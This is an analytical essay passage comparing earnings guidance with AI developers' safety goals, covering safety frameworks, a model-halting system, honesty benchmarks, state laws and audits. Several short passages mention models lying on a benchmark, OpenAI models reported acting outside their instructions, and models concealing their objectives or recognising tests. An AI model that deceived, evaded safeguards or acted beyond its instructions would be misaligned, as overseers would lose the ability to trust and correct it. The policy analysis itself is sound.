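One reason for a manager to withdraw a forecast rather than widen it is that a wide range publishes her worst case. If she replaces a forecast of $2.00 to $2.10 with one of $0.50 to $2.10, journalists can report that earnings may fall by three-quarters. If she withdraws the forecast, investors may fear the same drop, but she has not given them a figure for it. Withdrawing also removes the risk that earnings will miss even the wide range.

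Replacing a forecast with a new range also takes more work than retracting it, which takes one sentence. Over 90% of the managers surveyed by Call and colleagues said that projections from individual business units were very important to their company's internal forecast. In March 2020, a shop or factory manager who did not know when the site would reopen had no useful projection to send to head office.

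Managers at companies with a high risk of lawsuits were also more likely to say that they would suspend guidance if others in their industry did. A manager who withdraws guidance along with her competitors looks prudent, while one who publishes a very wide range may seem to be the only one who has lost track of her business. Call and colleagues did not ask managers why they chose one response over another, so these explanations are untested.

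Withdrawal is not the usual response to every shock, as the 2025 figures show. The two airlines differed again in 2026, when fuel costs rose sharply. United began the year with a forecast of $12 to $14, according to Newsquawk's *United Airlines (UAL) Q4 2025 (USD)*. It later cut this to $7 to $11, a range twice as wide, and in July narrowed it to $9 to $11, as Morningstar's *United Airlines gets hit by a $6 billion added-fuel-cost headwind* reports. Delta "reinstated" its outlook that month, which implies that it had again been without one. Both airlines bought fuel in the same market, so the size of the shock alone cannot explain why one widened its forecast and the other withdrew.

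## How precise AI companies' safety goals are

No AI company reports a figure for the safety of its models the way listed companies report earnings per share, so a developer that sets a safety goal has to choose what to measure as well as how precisely to state it. The leading developers have published many goals that an outsider could later call met or missed, but their precise goals mostly concern what the company will spend or do. When a goal concerns how dangerous a model may be, the company usually states it in words and judges the result itself.

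Safety goals can apply to inputs, procedures or outcomes. An input goal is about resources, such as computing power for safety research. A procedural goal is about actions, such as testing a model every three months. An outcome goal is about the models themselves, such as how often they lie or how much they could help someone build a weapon.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

The best-known input goal came from OpenAI. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team that would try to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

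OpenAI's compute pledge specified a percentage, the compute it applied to and a period, which made it more precise than most safety goals. It was still hard to check, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured. It was also easy to mistake for a larger promise. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 1,000 in 2027, the pledge would amount to 20 units, or 2% of the later total, but someone who remembered it as "20% for safety" would expect 200.

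OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of the smaller amount. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year into the four-year period. One of the two, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could in theory have met the pledge later by giving compute to other teams doing similar work, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

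### Anthropic's numbers and dates

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework states which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic expressed its outcome goal in words rather than numbers from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

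Anthropic's numerical targets applied to its procedures. It was to test its models at least every three months, spend 1% of compute on drawing out their full abilities during tests, and leave a sixfold buffer between current models and dangerous ones. These figures made small failures visible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had come three days late, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to confirm the buffer. In the same update it lengthened the testing interval to six months and replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with general requirements.

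A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from the original that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. The version now in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

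Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such arguments, it will match them or delay until it can. Like United's recession forecast, these promises depend on conditions that are hard to check, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions are met.

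The rewrite also added a set of goals that are much easier to check. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety projects with target dates, and the company logs every change to them. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". The next table lists the goals completed, changed or retired by 19 October 2026, based on the log and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier wordings.

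| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Had begun two by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Considered the goal fulfilled as of 8 July |
| List what a highly secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
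| Build a prototype that can trace outputs to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Check training data and models more systematically against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; goal retired on 19 October |
| Find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

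This is a respectable record, and Anthropic published the parts that went less well. But no entry in the log is marked simply "missed". Anthropic postponed the May target ten days before it was due, saying it had moved staff to more urgent security work. A listed company that lowers its guidance shortly before reporting results avoids a miss in much the same way, although investors still see the cut.

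The retired goal is the most informative. Anthropic had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were safe, which means attacking those arguments to find flaws, but it reported doing so less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a promised check on training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. "Thoroughly" is vague enough that Anthropic could have declared success, so it was more candid than its wording required.

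The last goal in the table had a much clearer test. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways to get a model past its safeguards. It compared their best results with its own automated system's on eight questions, each tested against three generations of safeguards. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used only its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic also ran and judged the test itself, though it had published the standard eight months earlier.

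### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's most precise current goal is also procedural. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains models from training to public release. One measure is a central system that can stop models running in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The output is also supposed to stop if the system fails.

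Output that continued for 36 seconds after such a decision would contradict this claim. The claim describes what the system can do now, so testing it doesn't require waiting for a future date. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision, not from when a model begins to misbehave. If OpenAI's monitoring took ten minutes to raise an alarm and an employee took another five to decide, the model could act for 15 minutes and 35 seconds without breaching the limit. The limit is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a model could do before it is stopped, although it is a good measure of how fast OpenAI can stop it after deciding to.

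A company can also miss an exact deadline with little consequence. In February 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a draft safety framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months (xAI, 2025). The update came on 20 August, about three months late. Anyone could see this without access to xAI's computers, so it is a cleaner test than either OpenAI's pledge or its halt time.

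### Limits on what a model may do

The framework that xAI released that August contained a rare numerical limit on an outcome. Before deploying a model, xAI required it to be dishonest less than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that measures whether models knowingly make false statements. xAI reported passing rates of 43% for Grok 4 that month, and 49% and 46% for the two versions of Grok 4.1 in November.

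The limit was falsifiable, but it was lenient and perhaps aimed at the wrong thing. A model could lie in 49 of 100 tests and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model acting catastrophically against its developers' wishes. The result can also depend on the instructions a model is given. *The MASK Benchmark*, a paper by the benchmark's developers, reports that telling models to always be honest improved their honesty by about 12%, which could decide whether a model near the limit passes.

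xAI has since become less precise. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it describes testing honesty on a modified version of MASK, so the new scores may not be comparable with the old limit. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) still lists deception among the behaviours it trains against and measures, but its section on loss of control no longer sets a maximum rate. It promises to go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". An outsider could show that a model lied 55% of the time, but could hardly show that xAI considered a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

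Anthropic attaches a number to one of its outcome thresholds, which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. It considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, or two years' progress in one, and if automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if improvements in computing and methods normally combine to produce a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace would produce about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

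This kind of threshold works differently from an earnings target. Reaching it is a failure only if the company doesn't notice or doesn't add the safeguards it had planned.

The number is less exact than it looks, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, saying that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means a yearly gain of 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and no current measure of AI progress could reliably detect that difference. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed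 the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This counts against the idea that developers use loose definitions only to escape their own rules, since Anthropic could have kept reporting a factor slightly below two. However, the declaration was less of a burden than a duty to pause would have been, since the safeguards Anthropic had planned for this stage were largely projects already on its roadmap. Outsiders can't check the decision properly because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

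Other outcome thresholds have no number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" risk level at which the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cyberattacks, a model reaches this level if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In July 2026, after some of OpenAI's models had acted outside their instructions, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the company had reached this level. The promised response is clear, but people can disagree about whether an attack is "new" or its target "well-defended".

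Google DeepMind also defines its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, in words rather than numbers. In its September 2025 framework, a model reached the level for cyberattacks if it gave attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply this definition, someone has to estimate how much harm attackers would do with and without the model, then decide how much is severe. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these definitions to identify the most critical threats. In April 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026) added "tracked" levels. More levels can give earlier warning, but they do not make it easier for an outsider to tell when a model has reached one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on the company's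 internal judgement.

### The goals on the guidance scale

The table below grades the main examples by the forms used for earnings guidance. For thresholds that trigger a response, a miss means crossing the threshold without responding as promised.

| Goal | Threshold and date | Who measures it | What would be a miss | Closest form of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | | |
| OpenAI's compute pledge | 20% of compute secured by July 2023, over four years | OpenAI | A smaller share | Point |
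| **Procedures** | | | | |
| Anthropic's testing interval, 2023 | Three months, recurring | Anthropic | A longer gap | Maximum |
| Anthropic's search for jailbreaks | As good as outside testers by 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | Weaker findings overall | Minimum |
| OpenAI's halt time | 35 seconds, now | OpenAI | Output after 35 seconds | Maximum |
| **Outcomes** | | | | |
| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | Below 50% on MASK, at deployment | xAI | Deployment at 50% or more | Maximum |
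| xAI's risk criterion, 2026 | "Acceptable" risk, before release | xAI | Release despite unacceptable risk | Words |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Double the pace of progress, no date | Anthropic, with some review by METR | No added safeguards | Minimum |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Described in words, no date | OpenAI | Continued development | Words |
| Google DeepMind's level for cyberattacks, 2025 | Harm "at severe scale", no date | Google DeepMind | No added safeguards | Words |

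Companies often set precise goals for procedures but rarely for outcomes. The table has only one input goal, from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how companies usually treat inputs. The examples are prominent goals, not a random sample, so the proportions in the table are not by themselves evidence of how common precise goals are overall.

Most of the numerical goals are minimums or maximums. Choi and colleagues rank these as no more precise than forecasts in words, which would be misleading here. Safety limits usually matter in only one direction, so it would be fine if a model stopped in ten seconds instead of 35. A maximum of 35 seconds is also much easier to falsify than "acceptable risk", so the useful distinction for safety goals is whether a goal has a stated boundary.

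The table also shows that a number is not enough for outsiders to check a goal. The company measures its own performance in every row, and in several rows only the company has the data. An earnings forecast of "at least $0.50" and a promise of "at least 20% of our compute" have the same form, but only the earnings forecast can be compared with a published result.

### How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

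Independent reviewers have also found the frameworks weakest on measurable limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

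Two of the most common gaps were about precision. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The low scores partly reflect this choice of comparison, since aviation engineers can estimate such probabilities from decades of flight records and AI developers have no similar data.

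The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades whole companies instead of just their frameworks. It sends each company a questionnaire, and a panel of experts grades the company on its answers and on public evidence. In its winter 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. These grades cover many things besides how a company words its goals, so they are weak evidence about precision. However, xAI had the clearest numerical limit of the four and the lowest grade, which suggests that the panel gave little credit for having one such limit.

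METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements, such as capability thresholds, appear in twelve developers' policies, without scoring the policies. Such a count can show that thresholds are widespread, but it doesn't distinguish thresholds described in words from those with numbers.

All of these comparisons cover frameworks from 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and the latest versions from xAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the most useful outside work in 2026 has instead examined whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this, even though "very low" risk has no numerical boundary.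 So a goal stated in words can still be criticized, but doing so takes an expert with private access many pages, while anyone can compare two numbers such as 49% and 50%.

### Why the companies want flexibility

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all justify imprecise safety goals by saying they don't yet know how to measure what matters. When Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024, it said predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It now argues that fixed lists of safeguards are too rigid for future models, and prefers to require "a strong argument" that a model is safe. xAI calls scenarios in which people lose control of AI "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes rigorous, evidence-based safety arguments as an "aspirational north star", and says new abilities make it hard to match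 the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

AI companies have a good reason to word their outcome goals loosely, which is that they don't know how likely a catastrophe is. A company that promised a one-in-a-million chance would be inventing the number, much like a manager who gives a point forecast without knowing what her company will earn. But a company with something to hide could give the same explanation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

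Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for loosening procedures such as the three-month testing interval, since a company can easily tell whether three months have passed. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because its teams were rushing tests when they could have been improving them. That may well be true, since a safety team facing a deadline can resort to quick tests, just as a manager facing a quarterly target can postpone research. But Anthropic lengthened the interval just after missing the shorter one. A company that wanted better tests could also have kept the three-month interval for basic tests and added a slower schedule for thorough ones.

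Anthropic's other main reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This is an argument against promising to pause regardless of what rivals do. It doesn't justify a vague threshold, because a company could define a danger level exactly and still make its response depend on other developers.

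Anthropic's later conduct gives this reason some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, calls for legislation that includes speed limits on AI development. Someone who used competition only as an excuse would have less reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, although asking for a law is much easier than obeying one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had removed the explicit language about pausing from its policy only nine months earlier. The lack of a firm promise was evidently a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, just as OpenAI's firm promise of compute had been a poor guide to what OpenAI would do.

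*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, accepts part of the case for flexibility, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its roadmap or risk reports.

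## Who measures and who punishes a missed AI safety goal

Earnings guidance has force because an auditor checks the accounts on a known date, the process repeats, analysts ask for numbers, and managers who miss lose credibility. As of December 2026, AI developers face much weaker versions of all four conditions when they set safety goals. Three US states have passed laws that add some of the missing pressure. These laws hold a developer to its own promises but let it decide how exact those promises are, so they could make safety goals either vaguer or more precise.

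### An audited result on a fixed date

A listed US company reports its results every quarter, and outside accountants audit the annual figures under rules the company did not write. A manager who forecasts earnings per share of $2.00 knows roughly when the company will report the result and has only limited influence over it.

An AI developer usually measures its own performance against its safety goals, and often decides when the results are due. If a company promises that a model will pass an honesty test before deployment, the result is due whenever the company decides to deploy. If the score is too low, the company can train the model further and test it again.

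An AI developer can retest a model that misses its safety goal, whereas a listed company cannot repeat a quarter to get a higher profit. Retesting is reasonable if the model has improved, but it also gives the model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 50% dishonest answers, the model's true rate is 51%, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The model would pass a single test about 37% of the time and at least one of four tests about 84% of the time.

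From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and an audit summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

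The auditor will check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, not how dangerous its models are. The audit can therefore be only as strict as the framework. A developer that promised to test every three months would fail if it tested after four, but it could hardly fail if it had only promised to test "regularly". An accountant's audit of earnings, by contrast, is equally strict whether the company forecast a single number or made no forecast.

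### Repetition

Quarterly guidance produces eight results in two years, enough to cast doubt on a manager's claim to be 90% sure of her ranges. Few safety goals have stayed the same for that long. Anthropic went from version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.4 in less than three years, and xAI moved to a modified honesty benchmark within a year of setting its limit. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but the track record has to start over each time the measure changes.

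Procedural goals could produce a track record quickly. If OpenAI tested its 35-second halt every month and published the times, outsiders would have 12 results after a year.

For catastrophic outcomes, though, even a perfect record is only weak evidence that a developer met its goal. Suppose a developer promises that its models have at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one if the true annual risk were 1%, and about a 60% chance if the risk were 5%.

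Smaller incidents are more informative because they happen more often. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. But the information will be anonymised and aggregated, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The public may learn whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but not which company has the worst record.

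### An audience that asks for numbers

Analysts use a company's earnings guidance directly in their forecasts, so a manager who gives guidance without numbers can expect questions. Groups such as METR and the Future of Life Institute, along with some journalists and bloggers, also read safety goals closely. They can show that a goal is vague or that a company's evidence is weak, but they have no equivalent of the analysts' consensus forecast.

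One might expect a stock market listing to bring such an audience. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq in November, raising $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its public benefit purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation, it must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by its conduct. The purpose has no threshold or date, so a shareholder could not identify a year in which the company failed to meet it.

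Anthropic's prospectus is far more detailed about what could go wrong. Its risk factors are about 69,800 words long, against 15,600 for Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

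These are warnings rather than targets, and like the forecast "we may not meet expectations", they cannot turn out to be wrong. That is normal for risk factors, which exist partly to protect a company from lawsuits. An exact safety target in this document would also have carried legal risk, because the safe harbour for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering, and investors can sue over an untrue statement in a registration statement without proving intent to deceive.

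Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and left any slowdown in AI development to industry-wide action. Both could be right, since Nolan compared the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compared it with Anthropic's earlier statements.

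Neither complaint is about a missed number, whereas the financial figures were immediately judged against expectations. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and calls that growth disappointing. He says the value of Anthropic implied by prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news.

Listing on a stock exchange probably won't create the same pressure on safety by itself. Google DeepMind's parent company has been listed since 2004, yet Google DeepMind still defines its danger thresholds in words. Insurers might be more demanding, because they need to estimate both the likelihood and the size of a loss to set a premium. But Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from the worst outcomes. Insurers are more likely to ask for figures on ordinary losses, such as data breaches.

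### A penalty that follows a miss

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a developer that missed a safety goal risked little beyond bad publicity. The law added a fine for violations, which include failure to comply with the developer's "own AI framework." New York and Illinois have since adopted the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

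| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Developer must follow its own framework | Yes, with a penalty for breach | Same core template as California | Same core template, and an auditor checks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
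| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Numerical limits on risk in the framework | Not required | Not required | Not required |

All three laws specify the subjects a framework must address. The Illinois list, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, covers assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the developer's own use of its models. A developer must address each subject, but can do so with either a number or a general description.

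California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no numerical threshold for probability, and the developer decides what chance of such an incident is too high.

Developers may also change their frameworks. In California, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore avoid a violation by lowering a goal before missing it, though readers can see the change.

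Lawmakers softened the penalties before the laws took effect. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a second analysis by the California Legislature. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

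A $1 million fine is tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. If delaying a model for a week cost the company even 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $13 million. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay the fine than wait.

The fine may still matter more than its size suggests, because it comes with an official finding that a company broke a safety promise. Customers and journalists would notice that finding. Most managers who forecast EPS expected to lose credibility after a miss, while few expected lawsuits. SpaceX took California's and New York's laws seriously enough to name them as regulatory risks for xAI in its prospectus, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

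A company can also limit what the fine applies to. Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance framework counts as the document the law requires, Anthropic could miss a goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching that document. It could still face action for misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

#### The federal inquiry

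The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act on promises made anywhere, including in a blog post. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both companies, which were under scrutiny over security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had issued subpoenas, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the subpoenas concerned consumer protection. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

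The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show that a claim would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. "Our system halts a model within 35 seconds" is such a claim if the system takes two minutes, while "We take safety seriously" is much harder to prove false. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

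The FTC can bring an unfairness case without showing that a company made a false promise. If it treated careless testing as unfair to consumers whatever the company had said, vague wording would give little protection. The choice between deception and unfairness therefore matters a good deal for how developers write their goals. So far the inquiry has produced subpoenas and demands for testimony, which are a burden but not a penalty for missing a goal.

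#### Which way the share price would move

Investors have a clear reason to sell when a company misses its earnings guidance, because the company is worth less than they thought. A missed safety goal doesn't give them the same reason. If a developer skips a promised round of tests and releases a model two months early, its revenue may rise. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic tells investors it will fall behind its rivals if it does not use its models to speed up its own research. Shareholders who believe this may prefer a missed safety goal to a delay, at least until the miss causes an accident or a fine.

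### The example of corporate climate targets

Corporate emissions targets lie somewhere between earnings guidance and AI safety goals. They usually have a number, a date and an accepted unit (tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent), but they are voluntary and do not concern profit. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) covers 1,041 companies whose targets were due in 2020.

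Only 88 of the companies reported missing their targets, but another 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared. When 2020 arrived, for example, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and the airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

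Because some companies dropped their targets, the true failure rate is uncertain. It could be anywhere from about 8%, if all of those companies would have met their targets, to 39%, if none would have. The pandemic also reduced travel and production in 2020, which must have helped some companies reach targets they would otherwise have missed.

The press covered three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' share prices, the tone of their media coverage or their environmental ratings. With only 88 failures, a small fall in share prices would be hard to detect, but a reaction like the one to missed earnings would probably have shown up. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved media coverage and ratings.

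Companies thus gained from announcing a target and lost little by missing it. A company in that position has no need to be vague, because it can announce an exact figure, take the credit and say nothing when the date arrives. In the width model, too, a manager who faces a very small penalty for a miss chooses a point forecast.

This complicates the idea that AI companies state their outcome goals loosely to escape punishment. If there were no penalty, one might expect companies to set exact goals and later abandon them, as OpenAI did with its compute pledge. Loose wording suggests that companies either fear some penalty or cannot put a number on the outcome.

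AI developers would also find it harder to drop a goal unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues had to trace more than a thousand companies, most of which attract little attention for their climate policies. Leading AI developers are few, and outsiders compare each new version of their frameworks with the last. Fortune reported the failure of OpenAI's compute pledge within a year, although no law required OpenAI to disclose it.

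### Vaguer promises or more numbers

The state laws could make safety goals either more or less precise. Developers may become vaguer, because the laws punish them for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework would have good reason to replace "every three months" with "at appropriate intervals". The short-selling pilot offers some support for this prediction, since bad-news forecasts seemed to become less precise when bad news became more costly, but that result is fragile.

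The rival prediction is that audits and regular reporting will make numerical safety targets normal. An auditor cannot easily certify that a risk was "acceptable", and may ask the developer for something measurable. Once one company publishes a figure, readers can ask the others for theirs. Earnings guidance moved toward numbers after Regulation FD, when ranges became the usual form. But those companies already had a unit to report in and an audience that wanted numbers.

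The first year of SB 53 fits both predictions. xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026, six months after the law took effect. Anthropic added dated roadmap goals in February, but they are not firm commitments, so it may have added precision where the penalty for a miss is weakest. Neither change is evidence of the law's effect, since Anthropic had begun loosening its numerical procedures in 2024, before SB 53 existed.

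Evidence from 2027 onwards could separate the two predictions better.

| What to compare | If penalties make goals vaguer | If audits make numbers normal |
|---|---|---|
| Successive versions of the frameworks the laws require | Numbers disappear, most of all after a first fine | Numbers appear, most of all after the first Illinois audits |
| A company's legal framework and its voluntary documents on the same subject | The voluntary documents are more precise | The legal framework is at least as precise |
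| Developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue | Those above become vaguer | Those above become more precise |
| Illinois audit summaries | Auditors approve general wording | Auditors ask for measurable criteria, and the next version includes them |

Comparing a company's own documents is probably the most useful, because it can rule out ignorance as the reason for vague wording. If a company writes "regularly" in a document it can be fined for violating and "every three months" in one it can't, it knew enough to be precise. A vague framework on its own can mean that the developer doesn't know enough to be precise, and a change in wording over time can reflect new knowledge.

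Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold is cleaner in theory but will involve very few companies. The two groups may also differ in other ways that matter, such as whether they have a legal department. Large developers will probably write one framework for all three states, so comparing states won't reveal the effect of any one law.

New York's penalties begin in 2027 and the Illinois audits in 2028, which makes the two predictions a little easier to test separately. If precision fell during 2027 and rose after the first audits, that would suggest both were partly right. Researchers should also count inputs, procedures and outcomes separately, because developers might add numbers for procedures, which an auditor can check easily, while making their outcome goals vaguer. A single average could then show no change.

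### The lack of a unit for safety

All of these comparisons assume that developers could be more precise if they chose. But a vague outcome goal may be the honest one, because safety has no agreed unit, whereas earnings have accounting standards and emissions are measured in tonnes. A model's rate of false statements, its resistance to jailbreaks and its usefulness to someone building a weapon cannot be added together, and nobody knows how any of them translates into a probability of catastrophe.

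The problem could also get worse if models learn to conceal their objectives, a risk Anthropic warns of in its prospectus. A good test score might then mean either that a model is safe or that it recognised the test. A legal duty to publish a number would give developers a reason to improve the score whether or not the model became safer.

The usual reply is that a developer can set goals for inputs and procedures without a unit of safety. It can state exactly how much computing power its safety researchers will get, how often it will test its models, how quickly it can stop one, and when it will publish a report. An outsider with access to the records could check all of these.

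But a company could keep every such promise and still release a dangerous model. Exact procedural goals may even draw effort away from the outcome, as Anthropic said of its three-month testing interval. Precise procedures provide evidence about whether a developer does what it says, but only weak evidence about whether that is enough.

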